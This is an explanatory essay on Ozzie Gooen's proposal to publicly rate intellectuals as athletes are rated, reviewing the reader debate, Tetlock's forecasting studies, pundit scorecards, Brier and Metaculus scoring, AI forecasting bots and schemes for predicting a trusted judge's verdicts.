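# Ozzie Gooen's proposal to hold intellectuals to athlete-like public standards

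## What Gooen proposed and how readers answered

In the short essay *Can we hold intellectuals to similar public standards as athletes?* (2020), Ozzie Gooen asks why anyone can look up dozens of measures of a basketball player but find very little to help them decide how far to trust a famous academic. Gooen works on forecasting and evaluation, and in 2019 he started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit for that work. QURI no longer has any staff, according to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*. He published the essay on 7 October 2020 on LessWrong, a community blog about how to reason better. GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it with 84 points from readers' votes and 48 comments.

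The essay takes about three minutes to read and contains no data. In the comments, which are much longer, Gooen gave up part of what the title suggests and made the rest more specific.

### From LeBron James to Jonathan Haidt

Gooen begins with professional sport, which he thinks may be the meritocracy the public understands best. Each player's public record covers, by Gooen's count, thousands of attributes. When a player's performance declines, fans discuss it at length, and nobody is puzzled when the team drops the player.

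Teams use the records to choose players, and statisticians use them to work out which characteristics go along with long-term success. In baseball, this field is called sabermetrics. Its best-known story, told in Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, is about the Oakland Athletics, a team with little money that won games by signing players whom the usual statistics undervalued. It matters for Gooen's purposes that people first recorded a great deal, much of it of little use, and only later found out which parts were important.

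Gooen contrasts LeBron James, whose quality anyone can check in many tables of statistics, with Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who also writes popular books on morality and politics. He picked Haidt as a generally respected academic with somewhat controversial views. He adds in a footnote that he finds Haidt very interesting, so the doubts in the example are hypothetical. Gooen lists six ways a reader could find out how much to trust Haidt.

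The thorough methods take too much time. A reader could go through most of Haidt's work and run many "epistemic spot checks", which means picking individual claims out of a text and checking whether each one holds up. That would take many evenings for a single author. Or the reader could learn a fair amount of psychology, subscribe to the journals, and follow the critiques of Haidt and the replies to them. That is almost a second profession, and the reader would have to start over if the next author were an economist.

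The quick ways to judge an intellectual's work are weak. Citation statistics show how often other academics cite Haidt's papers, including when they cite a paper to attack it. The "Reception" section of his Wikipedia article contains whatever opinions its editors happened to collect, and readers still have to guess from these how good the work is. Gut-level rules of thumb are based on tone and credentials, which a skilled writer can have without being right. Asking friends works only if someone in the chain of friends evaluated the work thoroughly, which may not have happened if everyone relied on friends.

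Even a sound overall verdict on Haidt would be too coarse for what Gooen wants. Haidt's older work might be excellent while his motives have changed in the last five years, or he might be reliable on some parts of psychology but simplistic on philosophy. A basketball fan can find a similar breakdown of a player's strengths and weaknesses in a minute.

### Why it matters, and who would object

Gooen argues that choosing the wrong intellectual does more harm than misjudging an athlete, because a reader can lose time and money or end up with a systematically biased view of the world. He also considers the incentives of writers. If readers cannot tell good work from bad, and intellectuals know it, an author who spends another month getting something right gains no more trust than one who spends the month looking impressive. Authors will then tend to "signal harder in uncorrelated ways", putting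 their effort into signals unrelated to the quality of their work. On this view, public ratings would both inform readers and change intellectuals' incentives.

Gooen assumes that readers would reward accuracy if they could see it, and one commenter doubted that. The commenter wrote that pundits make their living by building an audience, that the media want outrageous statements from them, and that the public wants to hear its own opinions confirmed. There are fairly easy ways to hold pundits to account for accuracy, the commenter argued, so somebody would already be doing it if people cared. This seems right about much of television and less right about, say, a foundation that has to decide whose advice to act on. The incentive argument depends on how large the second kind of audience is, which the essay doesn't discuss.

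Gooen disagrees with people who think that reading a little of an intellectual's work makes it obvious whether they are good. He cites *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's study of experts' forecasts, as evidence that even famous and esteemed intellectuals are poorly calibrated, meaning that the things they call 80% likely happen much more or less often than 80% of the time.

Gooen expects a furious reaction to any organisation that published comprehensive grades. He thinks academics would call it an affront and an invasion of privacy, warn that people would misunderstand the metrics and ruin careers, and tell readers to go to the sources and make up their own minds. He is sure that athletes said the same when public metrics first appeared, though he gives no example. He writes that losers fight a new measure harder than winners support it, and that the losers here would probably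 be the least modest intellectuals, "a particularly nasty bunch". If the measure survives, he says, people come to accept it as normal.

In the comments, Gooen argued that a new measure adds information only if it sometimes disagrees with the old ones, but that this disagreement makes enemies of people who did well on the old ones. If a measure lasts long enough, he added, the people in power will be those who scored well on it, and they will defend it against its successors. He concluded that people should work hard to get such measures right, since they can become hard to replace.

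This plausibly explains why people would resist, but it does not answer the objections they would raise. For example, the warning that readers will misread a metric could be correct even if it came from a sore loser.

### What the proposal amounts to

Gooen asks for "thought out standards, rubrics, and metrics for quality" for intellectuals. He invites simple proposals that might bring many of the benefits without many of the drawbacks, but offers none of his own. When a commenter asked which metrics he had in mind, he replied that he had some rough ideas and wanted to think more before writing them up. He does not plan an athlete-style database of professors, and he mentions an organisation that hands out comprehensive grades only as something "one could imagine". He says that a long grading system like those in sport would probably be overkill, especially at the start, that it would be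 very expensive, and that he does not know who would pay. He guesses that reviews of intellectuals would draw fewer readers than reviews of television, but that each reading would have far more effect.

He is more definite about whom the standards should cover. He favours a broad definition of an intellectual as anyone who makes public claims about important and uncertain topics and has a substantial following. This includes columnists and bloggers as well as professors. The reason is that readers should have a way to evaluate the people they follow on such topics.

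Several commenters thought Gooen had overlooked the financial incentive behind good sports statistics. A baseball team that uses better metrics to hire players beats teams that don't, so there is money in finding those metrics. One commenter observed that plenty of comparable information about academics already exists, but it is scattered across biographies and CVs, and no institution has the same incentive to gather it as a sports league or broadcaster.

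### "Fundamentally not possible"

In the bluntest reply, a commenter called the proposal "fundamentally not possible" because the world, unlike a sport, has no rules or conditions for winning and losing. Anyone scoring intellectuals would have to treat certain concepts as settled, the commenter argued, and would therefore penalize intellectuals for doing their main job, which is to challenge accepted concepts and come up with better ones.

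Gooen answered that the commenter had either misunderstood him or was giving up very quickly. Even in sport the typical metrics do not match a player's value perfectly, and it took a good deal of investigation to piece the relation together. Somebody could easily have looked at the first baseball records and declared them too flawed to bother with, yet sabermetrics got to its present state over several decades. He also listed fuzzy things that institutions already grade:

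- the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials
- college admissions, which combine test scores, school transcripts and essays
- the yearly evaluations that decided which regional bands he could play in as a school musician
- the bar examination for lawyers and the licensing examinations for doctors

He added that modern Western law is mostly statutory, even though people could have objected that formal procedures would make it harder to account for unique circumstances.

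He said that he almost never sees intellectuals question concepts, and that they mostly use arguments, data and anecdotes to fight for one side or another. He added that if they really are good at devising new concepts, they could start with some for evaluating themselves.

This last criticism is fair, at least for many of the people Gooen's broad definition covers. The baseball comparison is weaker. Early baseball statistics were poor, but everybody agreed on which team had won, so a statistician could test a new measure by checking whether it correlated with winning. An essay in moral psychology has no final score, which was the commenter's point. Flawed measures can improve over decades if there is something to check them against. The examinations on Gooen's list also lack a final score, and they do show that a flawed procedure can be better than a few people's intuitions. But licensing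 examinations, for example, test newcomers on material the examiners already know, while a reader of Haidt wants to judge somebody who knows more about the subject than most possible examiners.

A second commenter made a milder version of the objection, saying that intellectual work is open-ended, so it is often better to assess the ideas than the people. The same commenter admitted to judging intellectuals partly by whether they share the commenter's own views and starting assumptions. It makes sense to trust people somewhat less if they hold a belief you think is false, as long as you still hear challenges to your own views. But a public rating could not use this test, because the result would be different for every reader. To give everyone the same result, the raters would have to decide which disputed claims are true.

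One reader also questioned the sports side of the comparison, pointing out that baseball is unusually easy to measure. Chess has the Elo rating, a single number based on a player's results, which predicts average performance well. But the reader said it fails for single games and particular pairs of opponents, and doesn't measure who prepares openings best. To judge that, chess players rely on the same rough impressions that people use to decide who is good at psychology.

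### Two questions in one title

Some of the disagreement came from Gooen's wording. A commenter told him that by asking about "similar public standards", rather than whether we can try harder to evaluate the quality of intellectuals, he had started two debates at once. The first was whether anyone can evaluate intellectuals with the statistical rigour that sport allows. The commenter thought this transparently impossible, because most intellectual work does not yield rigidly defined statistics, and where it does, people game them too easily. The second was whether we could try harder than we do now, and the commenter thought we probably could. As an example, the commenter mentioned scientists' existing work to catch fraud and statistical malpractice in published papers. The commenter expected nothing as crisp as sabermetrics from it, but thought that almost every area of life could use a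 little more statistical rigour.

Gooen accepted the criticism as fair and wrote that the comparison with athletes had been a thought experiment. He still thought clear objective metrics could be useful if people introduced them gradually, and he expected better AI to provide new kinds of statistics eventually, but he said the first steps would be "subjective reviews and evaluations and similar". Elsewhere in the thread he recommended mixing objective and subjective measures, as people do when they assess college applicants, civil servants, computers and athletes.

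This changes the proposal considerably, because reviews by judges do not need a final score and much of the "fundamentally not possible" objection no longer applies. Such reviews have other problems, and commenters soon asked who would evaluate the judges.

### The metric that already exists

Academia has long had a public measure of its members in citation counts, and commenters drew opposite lessons from this. One thought Gooen had made the Haidt problem harder than it is, because most academics would simply look at the citations to Haidt's papers. These show how his performance has changed over time and how he compares with others in his field, much as statistics do in baseball. Academics might also consider the standing of the journals he publishes in, or his h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each.

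Another commenter thought that people would game any such system, as academics game citation counts. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. For example, an author with twenty-one papers, of which twenty have thirty citations each and the last has nineteen, has an h-index of 20. If the author writes two more articles and cites the last paper in both, that paper has twenty-one citations and the h-index rises to 21, although nobody else has found the paper any more useful. Some databases leave out self-citations, but an author can also ask colleagues to cite the paper.

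Universities use citation counts much as baseball teams use their statistics, to decide whom to hire and keep, but a third commenter argued that the numbers work better in sport. Gooen called the current uses of citations arguably quite poor and agreed that ranking systems can do harm when people build them badly. By his own account, then, the one large existing experiment in scoring intellectuals is a warning. This is still compatible with his milder claim, because the flaws of a measure already in use are also a reason to look for a better one.

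### Gooen's own review

In LessWrong's yearly review, users look back at older posts and vote on them. *2020 Review*, the announcement for posts from 2020, encouraged authors to review their own work and describe what they would have done differently. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and 121 of the 400 nominated posts got one, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. GreaterWrong shows one review of the essay on athletes, apparently the one Gooen wrote himself.

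Gooen said he had enjoyed writing the essay and thought that it filled a niche and that some of the discussion was good. But he considered it one of his lesser posts, "pretty ranty" and short on factual evidence. He thought readers had probably liked it because it was so straightforward, and he found it "a bit over-rated" compared with his other posts and many by other people.

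## Scoring intellectuals by their forecasts

Gooen's essay cites only one study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Tetlock reported how well experts had predicted political and economic events over almost twenty years. Forecasts are a natural place to start rating intellectuals because they can be scored by whether the predicted event happened.

### What Tetlock found

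Tetlock recruited 284 people who made predictions as part of their work, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Dan Gardner and Tetlock, *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound, 2011). The typical question, according to Collins's book review *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, had three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each one was. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, roughly a hundred per expert.

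Tetlock measured calibration and also discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Somebody who always states the long-run frequency of an event is well calibrated but can't tell one case from another. He then compared the experts with several simpler forecasters:

- A "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each of the three outcomes the same chance. The experts did slightly better.
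- Undergraduates at Berkeley. The experts did much better, though Collins notes that commentary on the book rarely mentions it.
- Simple rules that predict more of the same. The experts did slightly worse.
- Formal statistical models. These beat everybody.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts in this project had done. People often retell its results as proof that experts are no better than chance. The paper also scores some leftover forecasts from the project that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, so a general verdict on experts hides the fact that expertise helps on some subjects.

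The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock as writing that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Louis Menand's review in *The New Yorker*, quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, makes the stronger claim that better-known experts made less reliable guesses. The claims differ because a famous economist might know as much as an obscure one and still say "certainly" too often.

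Readers can't use these results to decide whether to trust a particular famous economist, or to look up how Haidt would have done. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part, and Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the winners and losers were therefore "abstractions". The book supports a claim about the average expert and about a tendency among the well-known ones, but not what Gooen wrote about "all famous and well esteemed intellectuals".

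"All" is also too strong, because some of Tetlock's experts did noticeably better than others. He called the better group foxes and the worse group hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Foxes draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, while hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. Neither political ideology nor qualifications separated good forecasters from bad ones. These results support Gooen's proposal better than the finding he cited, because readers have a reason to want individual records if experts differ in accuracy and their qualifications don't show who is better.

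### Grading pundits by name

In 2011, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College published records of pundits' predictions in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* They listed the most widely read American newspaper columnists and the people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday political talk shows, then chose 25 at random and added the columnist George Will. They searched a sample of each person's columns and broadcasts from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that includes the 2008 presidential election, and found 472 predictions.

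The students compiled a dictionary of predictive words to rate each statement from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will absolutely happen), with 3 for a hedge. Two of them coded each pundit separately and then agreed on a final list. For the main score, a pundit gained a point for leaning the right way and lost one for leaning the wrong way, however strongly, and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten.

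The economist Paul Krugman came first. Of his 17 predictions, 15 were right, one was wrong and one was a hedge, so his score was 10 × (15 − 1) / 17, or about 8.2. Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the results for the other 16 were inconclusive. Hamilton College's press release gave different figures (nine better, two worse and fourteen neither), which add up to only 25.

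The students' data do not support their conclusion that pundits in general are no better than a coin flip, because they had too few predictions from most of the 16 to tell. A coin flip is also the wrong comparison when pundits choose what to predict. The columnist Maureen Dowd got credit for predicting a huge number of American troops in Iraq for a long time, and Hank Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, got credit for "We will work through this." The students remarked that many people in the top group had made easy predictions.

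The senior Democrats Chuck Schumer, Ed Rendell and Nancy Pelosi scored well partly because they predicted Democratic victories in a year when Democrats won. Liberals still scored higher when the students removed predictions about the November election, but the students were wary of generalising from one period. A similar study of 2004 might have ranked the same politicians much lower.

Even so, five undergraduates had named pundits and scored them, a small version of what Gooen would ask for nine years later. Its worst flaw is the scoring rule. A pundit who thinks an event is 60% likely gains 0.2 points on average by leaning yes and nothing by admitting doubt, and saying "probably" scores the same as saying "certainly". Pundits who wanted a high score would do best to stop hedging, which is the opposite of what Tetlock's results support.

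### How many forecasts it takes

The Brier score avoids this problem by using the stated probability. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each question and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose that a pundit gives the same probability for each of ten events, and seven of them happen:

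| Probability stated each time | Seven events that happen | Three that don't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 × 0.25 | 3 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 7 × 0.09 | 3 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 7 × 0.01 | 3 × 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 7 × 0 | 3 × 1 | 0.30 |

A pundit who always says 90% and is right seven times out of ten would get a respectable 4 on the students' scale, but the same Brier score as someone who says 50% every time. An equally accurate pundit who is always certain would get an even worse Brier score.

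Ten questions are far too few to show which pundit is better, though. If each event really has a 70% chance, the pundit who says 90% has a squared gap 0.08 smaller than the pundit who says 70% when an event happens, and 0.32 larger when it doesn't. On average, the first pundit is worse by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04 per question. The difference between the pundits changes by 0.40 depending on the outcome, so its standard deviation is 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error is 0.183/√*n*. The average difference of 0.04 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when *n* is about 84.

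Even with 84 questions, the observed gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. A grader would need about 170 questions to detect the difference four times out of five. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect, and about 37 are enough for the pundit who is always certain.

Pundits rarely volunteer enough predictions in their columns for anyone to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one. In the Hamilton study, George Will had the longest record, with 48 predictions, and the average was 18 per person. Many of the predictions depended on the same election, so they contained less information than their number suggests. Tetlock's experts supplied about a hundred forecasts each because he asked them to.

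With enough questions, differences in forecasting skill show up and last, so a long record is some evidence of how a person will do next. From 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, put its best 2% of forecasters into elite groups each year. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that these forecasters did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if their results had been mostly luck.

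### Easy questions and hard ones

Brier scores are hard to compare when people answer different questions. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2005) that the questions in Tetlock's study were too hard. As Collins explains it, Tetlock also offered only sensible answers, which helped random guessing because it could never pick something absurd, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. On easier questions, experts would have beaten chance by more. Tetlock's questions may therefore have made experts look worse than they are, while the Hamilton pundits may have looked better because they chose their own questions.

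A tournament can keep easy questions from inflating scores. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Metaculus (2026), a website where people compete at forecasting, scores them against one another on the same questions. Its "peer score" is positive for forecasters who do better than the others and negative for those who do worse, and the scores on each question add up to zero. Nobody gains much from predicting that the sun will rise, because everybody gives nearly the same answer.

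Metaculus compares two forecasters with a head-to-head score. If the event happens, the first forecaster's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the other's. If it doesn't happen, the same formula uses the probabilities they gave to it not happening. A pundit who says 90% when a reference forecaster says 70% gains about 25 points if the event happens and loses about 110 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the pundit loses about 15 points per question on average.

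A peer score still depends on the other forecasters. Zero means average for that group, so the same person would score lower among professionals than among beginners. Only people and programs that submit forecasts get a peer score. To score a columnist who never submits any, somebody would have to turn the columns into probabilities and find other forecasters to answer the same questions.

Until recently, that last step meant hiring human forecasters good enough to serve as a reference. They charge a lot and can take weeks, and few people would hire them to check a newspaper column. AI systems have changed this. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which ten professional forecasters and 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions,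 so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the selection. It then combined each group's forecasts and compared the two teams on 99 questions.

The bots averaged −1.25 points per question against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average had been −20.03. The best individual humans still had an advantage in 2026, when nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. But a reference forecast only has to be good enough to show whether a pundit's prediction was difficult.

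In the Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger used a commercial forecasting program to estimate how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The program took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Another program gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement suggests that a reader can now get something close to an expert forecast for $8, though it doesn't prove that any of the three forecasts is right. At that price, reference forecasts for all 472 predictions in the Hamilton study would cost less than $4,000.

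Whenever a pundit makes a claim, a grader could ask a program for a reference forecast and later compare the two. The grader has to ask at the time, because a program asked after the event might have access to the outcome. Dowd would gain almost nothing for saying many troops would stay in Iraq if the program had already given that a 97% chance, but she would gain a lot for being right about something it had rated unlikely. Reference forecasts make each question fairer, but they don't reduce the number of questions below 84, and pundits still have to supply those questions.

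### Claims that nobody can score

Much of what pundits write about the future is too vague to score. Tetlock and colleagues noted in 2014 that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the context. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.81 if the grader reads the phrase as 0.1 and 0.01 if the grader reads it as 0.9, so the score would depend on the grader's interpretation. Some claims have no agreed outcome, such as Dowd's prediction that "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary", which the Hamilton students could not score.

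Vague claims also leave room for excuses. Forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed tend to say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Precise wording helps but is difficult even for specialists. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its 2026 bot tournament. Some clear claims also take too long to settle to help a reader decide whom to trust. In 1997, Tetlock asked experts about the spread of nuclear weapons over the next 25 years, and he could not finish scoring their answers until 2022.

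A commenter on Gooen's essay objected that forecast records capture only one "layer" of intellectual work, that of people who make frequent, specific predictions about the near future. Those people may rely on somebody else's theory. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol predict household incomes well because they use George's theory of wages. They get good scores, but George gets none because he published the theory and never made a forecast. To give George his share of the credit, somebody would have to trace where each forecaster's ideas came from, and where George got his. The commenter added that readers would learn to trust Alice without learning why she was right.

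The IARPA tournament is a real example of this. Tetlock and colleagues, whose team won, warned in 2014 against assuming that the winners had contributed most to knowledge. Researchers in the losing programs found a way to distinguish forecasters who helped their group from free riders, and proposed a measure that they considered better than the Brier score, but the final ranking reflected neither contribution.

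As a partial remedy, Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing theories as well as people. Rival schools of thought would agree beforehand on what each expects to happen and how far they would change their minds if it didn't. George's theory would then have its own track record. Tetlock and colleagues also propose asking scientists to predict which published findings other researchers will be able to reproduce. A social psychologist like Haidt could then get a forecasting score, but it would test his judgement of other people's experiments, not most of what readers get from his books.

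Another commenter concluded more bluntly that readers who want good predictions should ditch the intellectuals and go to good forecasters. Forecasts that cost $8 make this much more practical than it was in 2020. They also weaken the case for scoring pundits to find somebody who can predict elections. Pundits' forecasts are still useful as a test of their explanations. If a columnist's view of the economy keeps leading to wrong predictions, that is a reason to doubt their explanations of it too. Wrong predictions are weaker evidence about moral or historical arguments, from which few predictions follow.

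Pundits can avoid being scored by predicting nothing. One participant in the discussion thought that many intellectuals learn to do this by making claims that sound confident but are easy to reinterpret afterwards. A commenter replied that refusing to predict could itself count against them, so that people with bad records and people who won't go on record would both be "second class", but thought this was probably too much to hope for.

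The Hamilton students found only six testable predictions in 20 columns by Kathleen Parker, and a public record could easily list that number next to her score. Comparing these counts would need some care, since a historian has less reason to make predictions than someone who writes about next month's election. Pundits could also pad their records with safe predictions, but these would add almost nothing to their scores if each prediction were compared with a reference forecast.

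An organisation could send the same hundred questions to many commentators and publish who had answered. This would stop commentators from choosing easy questions and give those who answered a longer record. But Tetlock's experts agreed to answer only because he promised not to name them. If most commentators declined, knowing who had refused would not help a reader choose between them.

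## Rating work that makes no testable forecast

Two years before his essay on athletes, Gooen suggested in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018) that forecasters could predict what a trusted judge would say about a piece of work. This method could be used even on work like Haidt's, whose claims no later event will settle.

### Predicting the judge

Gooen imagines a reviewer called Samantha, who scores research papers from 1 to 10. Many people trust her scores, but she is thorough and slow, and there are far too many papers for her to review. So other people predict her score for each of 100 papers, and at the end of the month she reviews ten of them, picked at random. Nobody knows beforehand which ten she will review, so the forecasters have a reason to try hard on all of them. Readers can use the forecasters' accuracy on those ten to judge how far to trust their predictions for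 the other ninety. Because Samantha reviews so few papers, she could spend 40 hours on each one instead of four.

Gooen wants forecasters to give a probability for every possible score, but single numbers are enough to show how the method works. In this invented example, a judge needs ten hours to rate each of 20 essays out of ten. Ana and Ben predict her ratings for all 20, and then she picks four at random to rate.

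| Essay drawn | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| No. 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| No. 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| No. 17 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Ana's average squared error is 1.75 and Ben's is 6.75, so Ana's estimates are the better guide to what the judge would have thought of the other 16 essays. She will typically be wrong by about 1.3 points (the square root of 1.75), though four essays are too few to be sure of either point. The judge has worked for 40 hours on four essays instead of 200 hours on all 20.

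Now suppose the judge dislikes chatty writing and took three points off essays 8 and 17 for it, when both deserved a 6. Measured against the ratings the essays deserved, Ana's error is still 1.75, but Ben's falls to 0.75. Ben rated the essays more accurately, but Ana gets the prize. To win next time, Ben will have to start marking down chatty essays, and the judge's prejudice will then affect the ratings of all 20 essays instead of four.

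The method therefore spreads a judge's opinion with little effort but does nothing to make it right. Gooen writes that forecasters in such a system would rarely be predicting the actual value of something, only the result of a particular evaluation. He hopes forecasters will write up arguments and evidence that help the judge, but warns that this could also bias her.

### A trial with a fact-checker

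*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how Gooen and several collaborators tried the method on Foretold, a forecasting site that QURI built and has since abandoned. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for the epistemic spot checks that Gooen mentions in connection with Haidt. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and spent three minutes on a first guess about each. Nineteen forecasters, mostly from circles around QURI, then predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research. She then spent six hours researching eight of the ten, drawn at random.

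The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about −4, like giving a 5% chance to something that happens, and so did the guesses of a second group, hired through a website for small paid tasks. These workers put in less effort, but they also didn't know who the judge was, a serious disadvantage when trying to predict her judgments.

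Before judging, Van Nostrand read the evidence in the forecasters' comments, with their opinions and probabilities removed. She and the forecasters may therefore have agreed partly because they had read the same evidence. The organisers call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy and suggest repeating the trial without showing the judge any comments.

They also checked whether she would rate the claims the same way again. She re-rated two of them after three more hours of research on each, and the other six after waiting a week and rereading her notes. Her ratings were highly consistent, but rereading the notes made the test easier, because they contained the reasons for her first ratings.

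The forecasters' time cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the work of organising the trial. According to the companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a given sum spent on them bought about 72% as much information as the same sum spent on her, so they supplied almost nine-tenths of the information she would have. Most of it came from the first two predictions on each question. A much smaller group might therefore have been better value, although the first forecaster was often one of the best.

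The claims were also the kind that a careful person can look up, such as how the average French wage compared with the British one before the Industrial Revolution. Predicting a verdict on a whole body of work in moral psychology would be harder. The companion post warns about this with the example of a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups she will fund. The crowd always says "none" and is right 99 times out of 100, but nearly all the money comes from the one exception. Forecasters who rate intellectuals could do equally well by predicting a mediocre score for every odd newcomer, but they would miss the few whom readers most need to hear about.

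One proposed improvement would help Ben by having forecasters state their own opinion as well as their prediction of the judge's. Somebody who predicts the judge accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't, so the organisers would give that person's opinion more weight. Forecasters would still be rewarded for predicting the judge's opinion, but their disagreement would at least be recorded.

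### Whether judges agree

A judge whose opinion changes from week to week is not worth predicting. On his LessWrong page of brief posts, *ozziegooen's Shortform*, Gooen gives the example of a highly respected philosopher asked on different dates whether moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is true. He writes that if the answers differ wildly, readers will doubt that the belief is worth much. He also worries that judges and readers may use the same term in different senses, and asks how anyone could know how far to trust a panel of experts on questions such as how much value an organisation has created.

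In 2020 Nuño Sempere, who worked at QURI for a few years, applied such a question to Gooen himself. He rated all the research Gooen had posted on LessWrong and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sempere estimated each project's value by intuition, scored it from 0 to 4 on each item of a checklist, and combined the two results. He concluded that many of the posts had brought little value, and that Guesstimate, Gooen's tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, was worth more than everything else combined.

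Sempere was the only judge, so the exercise can't show whether different judges would agree. He tried several formulas for adding up the checklist's items and kept one whose results matched what he already thought, so the checklist was not an independent check on his intuition. He judged Guesstimate by guessing the average value of a model built with it and multiplying by the roughly 17,000 models that existed.

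Gooen, who had advised on the project, thought the ratings were probably too kind. None of his projects got a negative score, and he was sure that at least one deserved one. He pointed out that evaluators may fear that the people they rate will hold a grudge, and that those who understand a kind of work best tend to already like it. He said he would have paid about $1,000 for the report, and at least $10,000 if he could have been sure it was fairly correct.

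*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes a later experiment in which Sempere asked six researchers he respected, including Gooen, to compare 15 pieces of writing. These ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each person spent an hour or two on the comparisons.

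The researchers ranked the works fairly similarly but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated his top work about 126,000 times as valuable as his bottom one. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about four trillion. Linch Zhang thought a question he had posted was pretty valuable, and the other researchers did not.

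They also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work at twice the value of a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. The first should then be worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared those two directly in the app, he said 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but in one case his ratings implied that one work was worth either 10 or 50,000 times as much as another, depending on which comparisons were used.

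Someone replying to Gooen's question about panels had suggested asking for ratios, so that a judge who gives everybody high marks would do no harm. Sempere's researchers were giving ratios, so generosity can't explain their disagreement. Some of the disagreement may have come from the word "value", because a few researchers were unsure whether it meant all the good a work did or only the good that would not have happened without it. More time might also have helped. One commenter proposed that they discuss their biggest disagreements and then rate everything again, but admitted that the most persuasive or prestigious people might win.

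The similar orders are somewhat encouraging, because a reader choosing whom to read needs an order more than a ratio. But ranking Shannon above a forum comment is easier than ranking two well-known psychologists, who would be much closer together. Sempere had planned to treat the group's average as roughly the truth and have forecasters predict it for new projects. After seeing the results, he wanted better ways to get consistent answers from judges before building on them.

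### Other ways to choose a judge

In the 2020 discussion, some commenters suggested using an app instead of an official judge. Each user would say how much they trust a few intellectuals, who would also have said how much they trust others. The app would use these answers to calculate how much the user should trust everybody else. Two users who trust different people could get different ratings of Haidt. In a reply on Gooen's shortform page, someone described a related system in which a community picks people who exemplify a virtue such as good judgement and gives more weight to voters who resemble them.

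Such a web of trust is a faster way of asking friends. If nobody in the chain has studied Haidt's work closely, its rating will only reflect his reputation. Even a supporter of the idea conceded that the results are entirely subjective, because there is never an outcome that shows who was right.

The economist Robin Hanson published a scheme for judging scientific papers the day after Gooen's 2018 post, and his *Intellectual Prestige Futures* extends the idea to scholars. In a century or two, historians would rank a random sample of today's scholars, perhaps 1%, by how influential each one should have been. Until then, traders would buy and sell assets that pay out according to that ranking, and universities could use the prices to help decide whom to hire. As in Gooen's scheme, people would bet on a careful judgement of a few random cases. Unlike Samantha, Hanson's historians could see which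 lines of research had turned out to be fruitful.

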